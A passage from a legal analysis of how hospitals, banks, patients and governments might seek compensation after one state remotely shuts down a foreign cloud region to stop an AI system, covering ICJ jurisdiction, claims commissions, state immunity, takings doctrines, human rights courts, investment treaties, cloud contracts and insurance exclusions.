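If A can withdraw its declaration at once but does not require notice before a case is filed, C should protest the takedown, give A time to respond, and then file without first threatening to sue. The protest matters because a legal dispute must already exist when the case begins. Once the Court has jurisdiction, later changes to A's declaration do not affect the case.

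C also needs its own declaration, preferably made more than a year before it sues. Iran made one in June 2023 and sued Canada the next day. Canada now refuses cases from states that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before filing, a restriction the United Kingdom already had. A government that depends on foreign cloud regions should therefore make its declaration before any dispute arises.

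#### Treaties that might give the Court jurisdiction

Treaties are the more common route. Only about a third of the Court's cases have relied on general declarations, according to Penny.

The broadest options are two regional treaties, the European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes (1957) and the Pact of Bogotá (1948), which covers much of Latin America. Under each, member states can take almost any legal dispute with one another to the Court. If A and C have both joined the same treaty, C could bring its sovereignty claim to the Court, subject to any reservations.

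Other treaties cover only their own subjects. Several U.S. friendship treaties, including those with Japan and Germany, let either side take a dispute about the treaty to the Court. D might use one if the United States carried out the takedown. But these treaties usually have an exception for essential security interests, and their trade protections cover only trade between the two countries. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court found that U.S. attacks on Iranian platforms did not qualify for the security exception, but still rejected Iran's claim because the attacks had not disrupted U.S.-Iranian trade at the time. A bank in D that rents servers in B could have the same difficulty.

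The ITU Constitution provides for arbitration rather than the Court. That could help C if B closed the region without notice, but the arbitration is compulsory only if both states have joined a separate protocol.

If the outage had disrupted air traffic, C might have another route. States can take disputes about the main civil aviation treaty to the council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, and appeal its decisions to the Court. Iran brought such an appeal against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom in April 2025 (International Court of Justice, 2025).

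D could consider a complaint at the World Trade Organization if A had promised to keep its market open to the services concerned. But WTO remedies normally aim to end a breach, and the region was running again after three days.

#### When the host state is not in the case

The Court may have to dismiss a case if deciding it would first require a ruling on the conduct of a state that has not consented. The rule comes from *Monetary Gold* (1954). In 1943 Germany took gold from Rome that belonged to Albania's national bank, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States held it after the war. Italy claimed the gold because Albania had nationalized the bank, in which Italians had invested. The Court declined to decide Italy's claim because it would have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy. Albania was absent, and its rights would have been "the very subject-matter" of the decision.

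C can avoid this problem if it argues only that A violated C's own sovereignty. The Court could then rule on what A did to C without deciding whether B had a duty to act on the warning. When assessing the plea of necessity, the Court could also consider whether A had time to ask B for help, since that is a question of fact and does not require a finding that B broke the law.

The danger is greater if B closed the region at A's request and C sues only A for helping, because A's responsibility would then depend on whether B had acted unlawfully. In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal complained that Australia had made a treaty with Indonesia over the territory's seabed. The Court refused to decide because it would first have had to rule on whether Indonesia had acted lawfully there.

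The rule would also block a claim against an ally that supplied access codes if the Court had no jurisdiction over A, because the ally is responsible for its help only if A's takedown was wrongful. C's best protection is to sue every state whose conduct it needs the Court to judge, or to persuade B to take part. Arbitration would not solve the problem, since arbitrators have applied the same rule.

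C can cite *Nauru* (1992), in which the Court could judge Australia alone because it did not first need to rule on the responsibility of the other two administering states. C should therefore not argue that A wronged B, even though the intrusion into B's servers makes A look worse.

#### Whether the Court may order payment for a justified act

If the Court accepts A's plea of necessity, it must decide whether it still has power to award compensation. That depends on how A consented to the Court's jurisdiction.

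The Court's Statute lists the legal disputes that general declarations cover, including disputes over the reparation due for breach of an obligation. A would argue that this category does not help C, because payment under Article 27(b) is not reparation.

But the list also includes "any question of international law". Whether customary law requires A to pay for a justified act is plainly such a question, and if that duty exists, refusing to pay would itself breach it. C therefore has the better argument under a general declaration, unless a reservation excludes the dispute. C should request this payment separately in its formal submissions, because the Court doesn't normally award what no party has requested.

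A treaty clause that covers only disputes about the treaty's "interpretation or application" is less likely to give the Court jurisdiction over C's claim. International courts have long held that such a clause covers disputes about reparation for breaching the treaty. C would need to extend that reasoning to compensation owed under customary law when the breach was justified. A could reply that it agreed only to let the Court enforce the treaty. Unless the treaty itself provides for payment, A's argument seems stronger.

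The Court has never had to answer this question because it has never upheld a plea of necessity. Even if the Court found that it had jurisdiction, C would still have to prove that the duty exists.

The UN General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on whether a state that acts out of necessity must compensate innocent states. A could not veto the request. The opinion would not bind A or award C anything, but it might give C's claim the legal authority it now lacks. The question would have to be general, because the Court could refuse to settle C's dispute with A indirectly.

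#### Time and collection

C should not expect quick payment. Costa Rica sued Nicaragua in 2010 and received its compensation judgment in 2018. The Court can order temporary measures sooner, but a 72-hour outage would end long before a hearing. It would be more useful for C to request an order to preserve the server logs.

*Corfu Channel* produced the Court's only compensation award of the twentieth century, as the International Law Commission noted in 2024. Albania did not settle the award until the 1990s. Nicaragua filed a detailed compensation claim against the United States in 1988 but dropped the case in 1991. The Security Council can enforce the Court's judgments, but the United States had already vetoed a resolution calling for compliance in that case. If A is a permanent member of the Council, a judgment may be useful to C mainly as pressure for a settlement.

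### Claims commissions

Governments sometimes create a special body to process claims from one event. It can hear individuals and companies as well as states, and can decide thousands of similar claims together.

The table draws mainly on Giorgetti and on the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025).

| | UN Compensation Commission | Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission | Claims Commission for Ukraine |
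|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Security Council, 1991, after Iraq invaded Kuwait | Peace agreement between the two states, 2000 | Treaty signed in December 2025, not yet in force |
| Who could claim | Individuals and companies, mostly through governments; governments and international organizations | The two states, for themselves and their nationals | People, companies and public bodies harmed in Ukraine, and Ukraine itself |
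| Mass claims | Grouped similar claims, used sampling and fixed sums, and put individuals first | Planned fixed sums, but mainly decided claims between the states | A register sorts claims into 43 categories; three-member panels will assess them |
| Time taken | Decided the last claims in 2005; last payment in 2022 | Final awards in 2009 | No decisions yet |
| Awarded | More than $52 billion to over 1.5 million claimants | About $163 million to Eritrea and its nationals; $174 million to Ethiopia | Nothing yet |
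| Paid | In full | Nothing, according to Giorgetti | Nothing yet |
| Source of money | A share of Iraq's oil revenue | No fund | Russia is expected to pay; other members need not |

Payment differed mostly because the money came from different sources. The Security Council could direct Iraq's oil revenue to victims, while Eritrea and Ethiopia had only each other's promise to pay. The Iran-United States tribunal had a special account that began with frozen Iranian assets and that Iran had to keep refilling.

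#### The Ukraine convention in late 2026

The convention creating the claims commission for Ukraine takes effect at least three months after its twenty-fifth ratification. By 1 October 2026, 40 states and the European Union had signed it, but only nine states and the EU had ratified it, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). Even if the remaining fifteen ratifications had arrived the next day, the convention could not have been in force before February 2027. A senior Ukrainian official's forecast of first decisions in late 2026 or early 2027, reported in Ukrinform's *Claims Commission may issue first decisions in late 2026*, therefore now looks unrealistic.

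Iceland was the first state to ratify the *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, on 28 April, according to Verdragenbank, a Dutch government treaty database. Germany's parliament approved it in October, Ukrinform reported. To take effect, the convention needs 25 ratifications, from states that together account for at least half of the register's 2025 budget. At the pace of the first five months, the twenty-fifth would come around May 2027 and the convention would take effect about September.

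Meanwhile the register, which collects claims but cannot award money, had received 195,000 and recorded about 65,000 of them by the end of September, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026).

Designing the commission took a long time, even with broad political support. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Convention* (2026) describes four preparatory meetings, followed by four rounds of negotiation with about 55 delegations. More than three years passed between the General Assembly's call for a compensation mechanism and the signing of the treaty, which would be a long delay for a hospital waiting for $6 million.

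#### Why these commissions do not fit a justified takedown

The Security Council declared Iraq liable when it laid the basis for the UN commission. The Ukraine convention likewise requires its commission to treat Russia as responsible, and Russia can join only if it accepts that responsibility. A would be very unlikely to join a body whose founding treaty described the takedown as wrongful.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia commission is a somewhat better model because it decided for itself whether each state had broken the law. But it could award compensation only for losses caused by violations. If a similar body accepted A's plea of necessity for the first 48 hours, C and E would recover only their losses from the last day.

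A claims commission for a shutdown would need a treaty that covers the resulting losses whether or not the shutdown was justified. The Iran-United States tribunal is a partial precedent. Its governing agreement covered debts, contracts, expropriations and other measures affecting property, and was not based on a finding that either government was at fault.

The treaty would also have to cover losses outside the host state. The Ukraine convention covers harm in Ukraine's territory and maritime zones and to its ships and aircraft. A treaty that copied this clause for a takedown in B could compensate the data center's owner but exclude the hospital in C, because the hospital's loss occurred in C.

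Funding is harder to arrange. Iraq had oil revenue that the Council could draw on and Iran had frozen assets, but A probably has neither. A might also be able to veto any attempt by the Council to create a fund. The commission would therefore need a deposit from A, or advances from other governments, before it began work.

A claims commission would be too expensive for three claimants. Ukraine's register, which does not decide claims, had a budget of about €7.4 million for 2025. A commission would make more sense if thousands of the region's customers had claims, because judging each one separately would take decades. The commission could also give hospitals priority.

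### The best route for C, D and E

C and E should give notice together, propose a short technical inquiry, and offer to arbitrate. They should limit the talks to about six months so that A cannot prolong them until memories fade and server logs disappear. The arbitration agreement should let the tribunal award compensation for a justified act, because most of their $10 million may depend on that power.

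C and E need to adjust this plan if A has accepted the Court's jurisdiction but can withdraw with immediate effect. In that case they should protest and file early, then offer to drop the case if A agrees to arbitrate. A may resent the lawsuit, but if they wait, they could lose their only means of forcing a decision. If a treaty or a six-month waiting period keeps A within the Court's jurisdiction, they can negotiate first.

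E should lead any case in court because it has the best argument that A broke an obligation. C can file separately or alongside E and submit evidence of what happened to patients. Neither should rely on the other's case to bind A in its own favor, because the Court's judgments bind only the parties to the case.

D should join the negotiations and ask A to include the bank in the arbitration and let the tribunal decide on the basis of fairness. D should not sue alone unless it finds a treaty that protects the bank and gives a court jurisdiction, because losing would weaken its position in any later settlement talks.

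## Claims that hospitals, banks and patients can bring themselves

The hospital, the bank and the patients can sue without waiting for their governments, which lets them control the case and keep whatever they win. But most courts will dismiss their claims before considering why A acted, usually because A is a foreign state or because the harm happened in another country. Insurers and cloud providers are more likely to pay, though their contracts also have exceptions for government actions.

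### The claimant's own courts

The hospital would prefer to sue in C, where its witnesses and records are. State immunity usually prevents this, because one state's courts generally may not try another state. Many countries make an exception for injury or property damage connected with their own territory. The exception began with claims over road accidents, but courts have since applied it to an assassination and, in 2026, to hacking.

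In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held by three to two that manipulating a British computer from abroad is an act in the United Kingdom. Under section 5 of the State Immunity Act 1978, a foreign state has no immunity for death, personal injury or damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Two Bahraini activists living in the United Kingdom say that Bahrain's agents, who were probably outside the country, infected their computers with spyware from about September 2011, and that they suffered psychiatric injury when they found out. The court ruled on assumed facts, so the activists must still prove their case.

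The majority mentioned hospitals, saying that a state that sabotages National Health Service computers from abroad infringes British sovereignty as much as one that sends agents to do it, and that serious injuries could easily follow.

This gives the hospital in C only limited help, because A manipulated computers in B and the hospital's own machines kept running. Even if C had the British statute, the hospital would have to identify something that A did in C, and the loss of a connection to servers in B looks more like an effect than an act. The hospital would have a stronger case if A's shutdown command had also reached software on machines in C.

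The type of loss also matters. Damaged disks are tangible property, but overtime, canceled appointments and lost profit are not, so the bank's claim almost certainly fails on this ground too. A patient whose condition worsened has a personal injury, but the claim still requires an act in C.

Patients may have a better chance in the host state's courts. Section 5 requires an act in the United Kingdom but does not expressly require the injury to happen there. If the data center had been in London, a patient harmed in C could argue that A had no immunity in an English court. The Supreme Court did not decide this point, and the patient would also have to meet the ordinary rules on when English courts hear claims against foreign defendants. The company that owned the servers would have a simpler case, because both the act and the damaged disks would be in London.

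#### Why the American statute is narrower

The corresponding American exception, in section 1605(a)(5) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, covers injury and property loss "occurring in the United States". American courts also require the entire tort to happen there, including the act that began it. As the UK Supreme Court noted, they have dismissed comparable hacking claims against Ethiopia and Russia for this reason.

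The American statute also excludes claims based on a discretionary function, which is roughly a decision that involves a policy choice. It excludes claims for interference with contract rights as well, and the bank's complaint closely fits that exclusion because A stopped a cloud company from performing its contract with the bank.

Keitner (2025), in *Statutory Copy-Pasting and Sovereign Immunity*, argues that Congress should remove the discretionary-function exclusion. Congress copied it from the law on suits against the United States, where it reflects the separation of powers between American courts and the American government, a concern that has little to do with foreign states. Until Congress acts, A would say that deciding how to stop a dangerous AI system was a discretionary choice, so the exclusion applies. The claimant could cite *Letelier v. Chile* (1980), in which a federal court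 held that Chile had no discretion to order an assassination in Washington, but the comparison is poor if A was trying to prevent deaths.

The bank might instead use the exception for commercial activity, which depends on the nature of an act rather than its purpose. In a decision published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court asked whether a private person could have engaged in similar conduct. Private hackers also disable servers, but the U.S. Supreme Court has required the kind of conduct that private parties engage in as trade, and breaking into a data center is not trade.

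| Law | Where the act must happen | Where the harm must happen | Property covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, State Immunity Act | At least one harmful act in the United Kingdom, possibly by remote means | Not specified | Tangible property |
| United States, Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act | Entirely in the United States | In the United States | Property, but not claims for interference with contracts |
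| Canada, State Immunity Act | In Canada, according to its Supreme Court | In Canada | Property |
| UN convention of 2004, not in force | At least partly in the country of the court, by someone present there | Not specified | Tangible property |

Courts in other countries may not follow the British ruling. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, Lord Leggatt dissented, saying that a person acts where they are, even if the effects appear elsewhere, and that no state practice supported a wider exception. The majority conceded that it knew of no earlier case in which a court had denied immunity when the foreign agent was outside the court's country.

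Military operations are even harder to challenge. The International Court of Justice held in 2012 that Germany was immune from claims over its armed forces' conduct in Italy during the Second World War. A could rely on that decision if its forces disabled the region during an armed conflict.

A claimant who wins may still struggle to collect, because a separate immunity protects state property. A court can usually let a claimant seize assets that A uses for commerce, but not its embassy or its warships. The hospital should look for commercial assets before it pays lawyers.

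### The acting state's courts

A has no foreign-state immunity in its own courts, but it can limit when people may sue it. Those limits are often strictest for operations abroad.

#### Tort claims against the United States

If A were the United States, the hospital would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some claims for wrongs by federal employees. The U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* bars nearly every version of the hospital's claim, including "any claim arising in a foreign country".

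American courts read that exclusion broadly. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a widow sued over her husband's death in Antarctica and lost because the U.S. Supreme Court counted even a place with no government of its own as a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Court held that the exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, wherever the government made the decision that led to it. The hospital therefore could not avoid the exclusion by showing that officials had planned the takedown in Washington.

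Other exclusions cover discretionary functions, interference with contracts, wartime combat and damage from a quarantine. A government lawyer might compare isolating an AI system to a quarantine, but the other exclusions would probably make that argument unnecessary.

An administrative claim might be more useful if the U.S. Army carried out the takedown, because Army rules in the Code of Federal Regulations lift the exclusion for discretionary functions when a claim concerns a "noncombat activity". The hospital would have to persuade the Army that disabling a foreign cloud region qualified, and other exclusions might still apply.

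These exclusions would at least help D show that the bank need not sue in A before D presents its claim.

#### The bombed factory in Sudan

An American court may also decline to judge a security decision. In August 1998 the United States fired missiles at the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, shortly after terrorists bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The US government said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued twice.

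They first relied on the Takings Clause of the U.S. Constitution, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. International Law Group's *Political Question* reports that the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case as unsuitable for a court to decide, and that an appeals court agreed in 2004.

In the second suit, the owners said that the United States had destroyed the factory without justification, failed to pay for it and defamed them. They later dropped their request for damages and sought, among other things, a declaration that the failure to compensate them violated international law. The full D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, held that this suit also raised a political question, so it did not decide the compensation issue, which is much the same as the one C faces under Article 27(b).

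The hospital can argue that its case differs from *El-Shifa*. According to the International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company and Salah El Din Ahmed Mohammed Idris*, the court spoke of foreign targets who challenge the wisdom of a retaliatory strike. The hospital was not a target, and it could accept that the takedown was wise and seek only compensation. That argument would be strongest if a civilian agency had ordered the shutdown. The court's broad reasoning also had only a narrow majority, because four of the nine judges agreed only with the result.

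#### When American police destroy an innocent person's property

A claim under the Takings Clause does not depend on fault, so it should suit someone harmed by a justified act. However, recent police cases have gone badly for owners. In Los Angeles, a fugitive hid in Carlos Pena's print shop, and police fired dozens of tear gas canisters through its walls, roof and windows. Lexipol, a company that advises police departments, puts the damage at more than $60,000.

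In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), Pena did not blame the officers and asked only that the city pay. A federal appeals court held that the city owed nothing if the officers had acted in the necessary and reasonable defense of public safety. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reports that the question of who should pay therefore remains open.

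The City of Los Angeles' *Brief in Opposition to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) says that all the federal appeals courts reach the same result when police cause damage by reasonable means. Law360's *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split* describes the lower courts as divided over whether the Takings Clause has an exception for policing. Both descriptions may be fair, since courts can reject the same claim for different reasons. A claimant therefore has some room to argue about the law but few successful cases to cite.

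The Pacific Legal Foundation's *When the police break and enter, who do you call for help?* defends the owners. It accepts a public necessity exception only for uncontained urban fires and wartime demolition. Even this narrow exception could help A after a takedown, because A would argue that it switched off servers to keep harm from spreading, just as officials once pulled down houses to contain a fire.

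The hospital has a more basic problem, because the government did not take or destroy anything the hospital owned. The Supreme Court also said in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the U.S. Constitution. The owner of the damaged servers would have a better property argument, but a foreign owner would face the same constitutional objection.

#### Burmah Oil and claims in Britain

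British law once offered more. In 1942, British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army, and in 1964 the House of Lords ruled for the company by three to two. The majority accepted that the destruction was lawful but held that the public should pay, because the government had deliberately sacrificed one owner's property for the public good. The judges distinguished this from damage done in the course of battle, for which the government would have owed nothing.

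Parliament canceled the company's claim through the War Damage Act 1965, which removed the common law right to compensation for property that the government lawfully destroys "during, or in contemplation of the outbreak of, a war".

The Act does not cover peacetime emergencies. If the United Kingdom took down a data center in peacetime to stop an AI system, the owner of any wrecked equipment could still cite *Burmah Oil*. The hospital could not easily do so, because the case was about destroying property.

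A foreign claimant would also face a defense known as Crown act of state. In *Rahmatullah* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that foreigners could not sue in tort over certain acts the government carried out abroad as authorized policy, including detention during military operations. The defense applies at least to operations that are lawful under international law. A valid plea of necessity might therefore matter in A's own courts too, where it could leave the claimant without compensation.

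#### Special sacrifice in France and Germany

French law is, in principle, more favourable to these claims. The state may have to pay for a lawful act if the act imposes a serious and unusual burden on a few people for everyone's benefit. In *Couitéas* (1923), a landowner in Tunisia had won a court order to remove several thousand people from an estate, but the French government refused to send troops because it feared unrest. France's highest administrative court held that the refusal was lawful, but that the owner should not bear the loss alone.

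The hospital could likewise argue that its patients suffered so that A's population would be safer. It would have to show that its loss was serious and special. If the takedown disrupted ten thousand customers, A could respond that the loss was too widely shared to be special. French administrative courts have also traditionally declined to review decisions about foreign relations, which may end the case before a court considers the hospital's loss.

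Germany has a similar doctrine called *Aufopferung* (sacrifice), which dates back to a Prussian code of 1794. It lets people claim compensation when they give up a personal right for the common good. In 1953 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied it to people injured by compulsory smallpox vaccination. A patient harmed by a takedown could draw on that case, because in both situations a state measure to protect the public injured someone.

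A related German rule covers the unintended effects of lawful conduct on property. In one case a farmer could claim compensation because a municipal dump attracted birds that ate the seed in nearby fields. The data center's other tenants were harmed in a similar way. But the rule protects existing property, not the chance of future profit, so it would not cover the bank's $12 million in lost profit.

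Claims over foreign operations are weak in German law too. In 2009 a German officer in Afghanistan ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers that killed many civilians. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the relatives' claims in 2016, holding that the ordinary law on official liability did not cover combat abroad. The Constitutional Court let the result stand in 2020 but expressed doubt about such a broad exclusion. It is unclear whether the exclusion would cover a cyber operation without combat.

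### Human rights courts

A patient can apply to the European Court of Human Rights if A is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The bank can too, because companies have some rights under the Convention. A hospital that is part of the government cannot apply, and neither can E's registry. The applicant must usually bring the claim in A's courts first.

The applicant must also have been within A's "jurisdiction". In human rights law, this term concerns whether a state owes duties to a person, not whether a court may hear the case. A's jurisdiction normally covers people in its territory but usually not people abroad.

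*Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023) may be less helpful than it first looks. Applicants living in the United States and Germany complained that British intelligence had intercepted their communications. The United Kingdom replied that they were outside its jurisdiction. The Strasbourg court disagreed because the interception and searching took place in the United Kingdom. It compared this to searching someone's house while the owner is abroad.

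The same reasoning would help a foreign customer if A shut down servers in its own territory, but it is much weaker for servers in B. The patient would have to argue that the interference took place in A, because A's officials typed the commands there, even though the servers stopped in B and the harm followed in C.

The later case of *Duarte Agostinho* (2024) makes that argument very difficult. Six young people in Portugal brought a climate claim against more than thirty states, arguing that emissions controlled by the other governments affected their lives. The court held that this did not place the applicants within those governments' jurisdiction. It worried that states could otherwise owe human rights duties to people almost anywhere. A takedown has more immediate effects than emissions, but the court would have the same worry about the takedown of a cloud region with customers in forty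 countries.

Cases about armed force are less consistent. In *Banković* (2001), the court rejected a claim over NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because the victims were outside the attacking states' jurisdiction. But in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), it held that Russia's attacks across Ukraine brought the people affected within Russia's jurisdiction. The court stressed that Russia had planned those attacks over a long period to take control of territory. A single 72-hour shutdown has little in common with that campaign, so the patient would probably lose.

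Two other bodies take a wider view. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in a 2017 advisory opinion that people harmed by cross-border pollution can be within the jurisdiction of the state that controls its source. The UN Human Rights Committee considers that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad if its activities affect them directly and foreseeably. A patient who nearly died could use either argument, but only against a state that has accepted that body's power to hear complaints. The United States has not accepted either body's power to do so. The committee's findings are also not binding in the way a court judgment is.

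A win might also bring little money. The applicants in *Wieder* received €33,155 for costs but no damages, according to PILA's *European Court of Human Rights rules that the United Kingdom's bulk interception* (2023). The court considered its finding of a violation sufficient redress. It would probably award something for serious physical injury, but the bank is unlikely to recover $20 million this way. The convention protects existing possessions, and future income normally counts only once someone has earned it or has an enforceable right to it.

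### Investment tribunals

Many investment treaties let a foreign company take a government directly to arbitration. The company must come from one treaty state and have an investment in the other's territory. These requirements exclude most of the data center's customers.

The takedown did not harm any investment the bank had in A. The bank rented servers in B, and many tribunals would not treat an ordinary service contract as an investment, because they look for a lasting commitment of resources and a share of the risk. Even if the contract qualified, it would be an investment in B, so the bank might have a claim against B, although A caused the loss.

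Tribunals have sometimes interpreted territory broadly. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, several allowed Ukrainian companies to bring claims over property there under Russia's treaty with Ukraine. But Russia controlled Crimea and claimed it as its own, while A neither controlled nor claimed the cloud region and only kept it offline for three days.

#### What the data center's owner could claim from B

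The owner is in a much better position, because a data center is plainly an investment. If the provider's parent company comes from a state that has a treaty with B, the parent may be able to claim against B for closing the region or for failing to protect it.

Many treaties promise investments "full protection and security". This requires B to take reasonable care to protect them, but not to guarantee their safety. The owner would argue that a careful government would have acted on the warning before A did. B can reply that it could not have stopped a foreign state's cyber unit, and that the promise covers only physical attacks. Tribunals disagree about the second point.

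*Asian Agricultural Products v. Sri Lanka* (1990) shows how such a claim can succeed. During an operation against rebels, Sri Lankan security forces destroyed a shrimp farm partly owned by a Hong Kong company. The tribunal could not establish that the destruction was deliberate or unnecessary. It still held Sri Lanka responsible, because the government had not first tried to remove suspected rebels from the farm's staff by peaceful means. The company received $460,000.

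By the same reasoning, B should contact the provider before closing a region and ask whether it can isolate the AI system. If B doesn't, the owner has a claim even if closing the region was sensible.

Some treaties also have a war-loss clause, which typically covers losses from armed conflict, riots and national emergencies. The usual version only requires B to treat foreign investors no worse than its own companies if it compensates anyone, so the owner gets nothing under it if B pays nobody. A stronger version requires payment when B's forces destroy property unnecessarily. The owner should check which version applies.

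An investment award is easier to enforce than most judgments against a state. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that members of the ICSID Convention, the treaty that created the World Bank's arbitration center, cannot plead immunity when an investor asks an English court to recognize an ICSID award, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms waiver of state immunity in enforcement of ICSID awards*. The investor must still find state assets that are not immune from seizure. Arbitration can also cost each side millions of dollars, so it makes sense for a data center's owner but not for someone with a $500,000 loss.

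### Cloud contracts

The bank can claim against its cloud provider without proving that any state did anything wrong. It needs to show only that the provider broke a promise in their contract, such as a guarantee that the service would be available 99.9 percent of the time. But the provider wrote the contract and will have limited what it has to pay.

Such contracts often make service credits the only remedy for an outage. They also commonly exclude lost profit and cap other liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A hospital that pays $100,000 a month could recover at most $1.2 million of its $6 million loss, even if it proved the full amount. A large customer may have negotiated a higher cap. Some countries' laws prevent a company from limiting its liability for gross negligence, which could help if the provider lost data through its own carelessness after A released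 the region.

The provider will also rely on force majeure, a clause that excuses it when events outside its control prevent it from performing. These clauses usually mention acts of government. The defense looks strong if A broke into the region. But if A ordered the provider to switch off one AI system and the provider shut down everything for convenience, the customer can argue that the order did not prevent the provider from serving the other tenants.

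Drone strikes on Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf on 1 March 2026 show how this may work in practice. Amazon said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. According to Abuwasel's *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026), Iranian state media justified the attack partly by saying that the U.S. military used AI systems hosted by Amazon. The attack was an act of war, not an attempt to stop an AI system that nobody controlled, but it had a similar effect on other customers, with three large banks in the Emirates reporting outages.

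Abuwasel, a lawyer who practices in the Emirates, expects local courts to reject a force majeure defense. In 2017 Dubai's courts ruled against an aviation company that had canceled a charter flight because Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. They held that the company had promised a result, not just reasonable effort, and that anyone who signs a contract during a regional war should expect military disruption.

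That reasoning would help customers less after a hosting takedown, because few providers would have expected one when they signed their contracts. This may change as governments start to plan publicly for takedowns. Abuwasel also writes mainly about refunds, which are far smaller than the loss a bank suffers when its systems fail.

Amazon gave its customers credits that cost it about $150 million, according to a *Forbes* report cited by Caplan-Fisher (2026) in *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers*. That may have covered many bills across two cloud regions and weeks of disruption, but a credit is not meant to replace a customer's lost business.

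Abuwasel thinks claims against the attacking state have almost no chance, and cites the *Cuba Submarine Telegraph* arbitration of 1923. In 1898 the U.S. Navy cut a British company's cables to disrupt Spanish communications during the Spanish-American War. The tribunal held that the United States owed nothing for a legitimate act of war. The hospital can argue that this award doesn't apply if A acted in peacetime. The cable company had also agreed to carry Spain's official messages, whereas the hospital only rented servers in the same building as the AI system.

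Patients have no contract with the cloud provider, but they may have a claim against the hospital. If the hospital had no paper procedure and an operation came too late as a result, a court in C could find it negligent. Such a claim raises no questions about foreign states, but it moves the loss onto a hospital that A also harmed.

### Insurance

Insurance is the hospital's and the bank's best chance of compensation, but they need a cyber policy that covers the failure of an outside supplier, which insurers call dependent or contingent business interruption. Ordinary business interruption insurance often pays only if the customer's own premises are physically damaged.

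Such policies usually have a waiting period. If it lasts 12 hours and losses build up evenly, the insurer does not pay for the first sixth of a 72-hour outage, so the hospital's $6 million claim falls to $5 million and the bank's $20 million claim to about $16.7 million. The policy limit may reduce the payment further, and limits for a supplier's failure are often lower than those for an attack on the customer itself.

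#### When the insurer blames a state

War exclusions are the main danger to insurance claims. After the strikes in the Gulf, an insurance specialist quoted by Caplan-Fisher said that a typical policy excludes war, and Amazon's insurance did not cover the damage.

Whether an insurance policy's war exclusion applies to a cyber operation depends on its wording. In 2017 malware known as NotPetya, which several governments attributed to Russia, spread from Ukraine and disabled computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not cover an attack on a company that had no part in any war. The parties later settled.

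Insurers have since written exclusions with such operations in mind. One version of the Lloyd's exclusion for state-backed attacks makes an exception for a "bystanding cyber asset", meaning an affected computer outside the country whose functioning the operation impairs. The hospital's rented servers were in B, so if losing the region impaired B's own essential services, the exception did not apply to them, even though the hospital was in another country.

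The insurer has to show that the exclusion applies, and in most legal systems a court will read an unclear exclusion in the customer's favor. If A denies the operation, the insurer may have trouble proving who carried it out. C should therefore coordinate with the hospital before publicly blaming A, because C's statement could give the insurer the evidence it needs to refuse payment.

Many policies also exclude losses from a government's order to seize or shut down equipment. If A orders its own company to switch off the region, or if B closes it, the customer might not be insured against the kind of takedown that is hardest to challenge under international law.

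An insurer that takes over the customer's claim gets no better rights than the customer had. It would face the same immunity in C's courts and the same exclusions in A's. It could also pursue the cloud provider, unless the customer waived that right in its contract. A large insurer with hundreds of similar claims may still help, because it can afford a test case that no single hospital would bring.

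### The best routes for each claimant

The ranking assumes that A disabled the region remotely in peacetime.

| Claimant | First choice | Second choice | Routes likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ($6 million) | Cyber insurance that covers a supplier's failure | Contract claim against the provider, up to the cap | Suing A in C; an investment tribunal; Strasbourg |
| Bank ($20 million) | The same kind of insurance | Contract claim, probably without lost profit | Suing A in D, because the bank lost nothing tangible; an investment tribunal |
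| Patients | Claim against the hospital, if it was careless | Suing A in B, if B's law resembles the British statute, or in A, if it compensates special sacrifice | Suing A in C; Strasbourg |
| Registry ($4 million) | Any insurance it has, then the hosting contract | Leave the claim against A to E's government | Human rights courts and investment tribunals |
| Owner of the servers | Suing A in B for damaged equipment, if B's law allows it | Insurance, or a treaty claim by a foreign parent against B for failing to protect the region | An investment claim against A |

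If A were France or Germany, the hospital might put a claim for special sacrifice ahead of the contract claim, because a liability cap would not limit the special sacrifice claim. If A were the United States, the hospital and the bank should probably not sue there unless D or C needs the case to satisfy the local remedies rule.

Claimants should notify their insurers immediately, since a policy may allow only a short time to report a loss. They should also check which claims any settlement with the cloud provider releases. If a bank accepts $1 million and releases "all claims arising from the outage", A could argue that the release also covers A when D's government starts to negotiate.

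## Settling claims and agreeing on payment in advance

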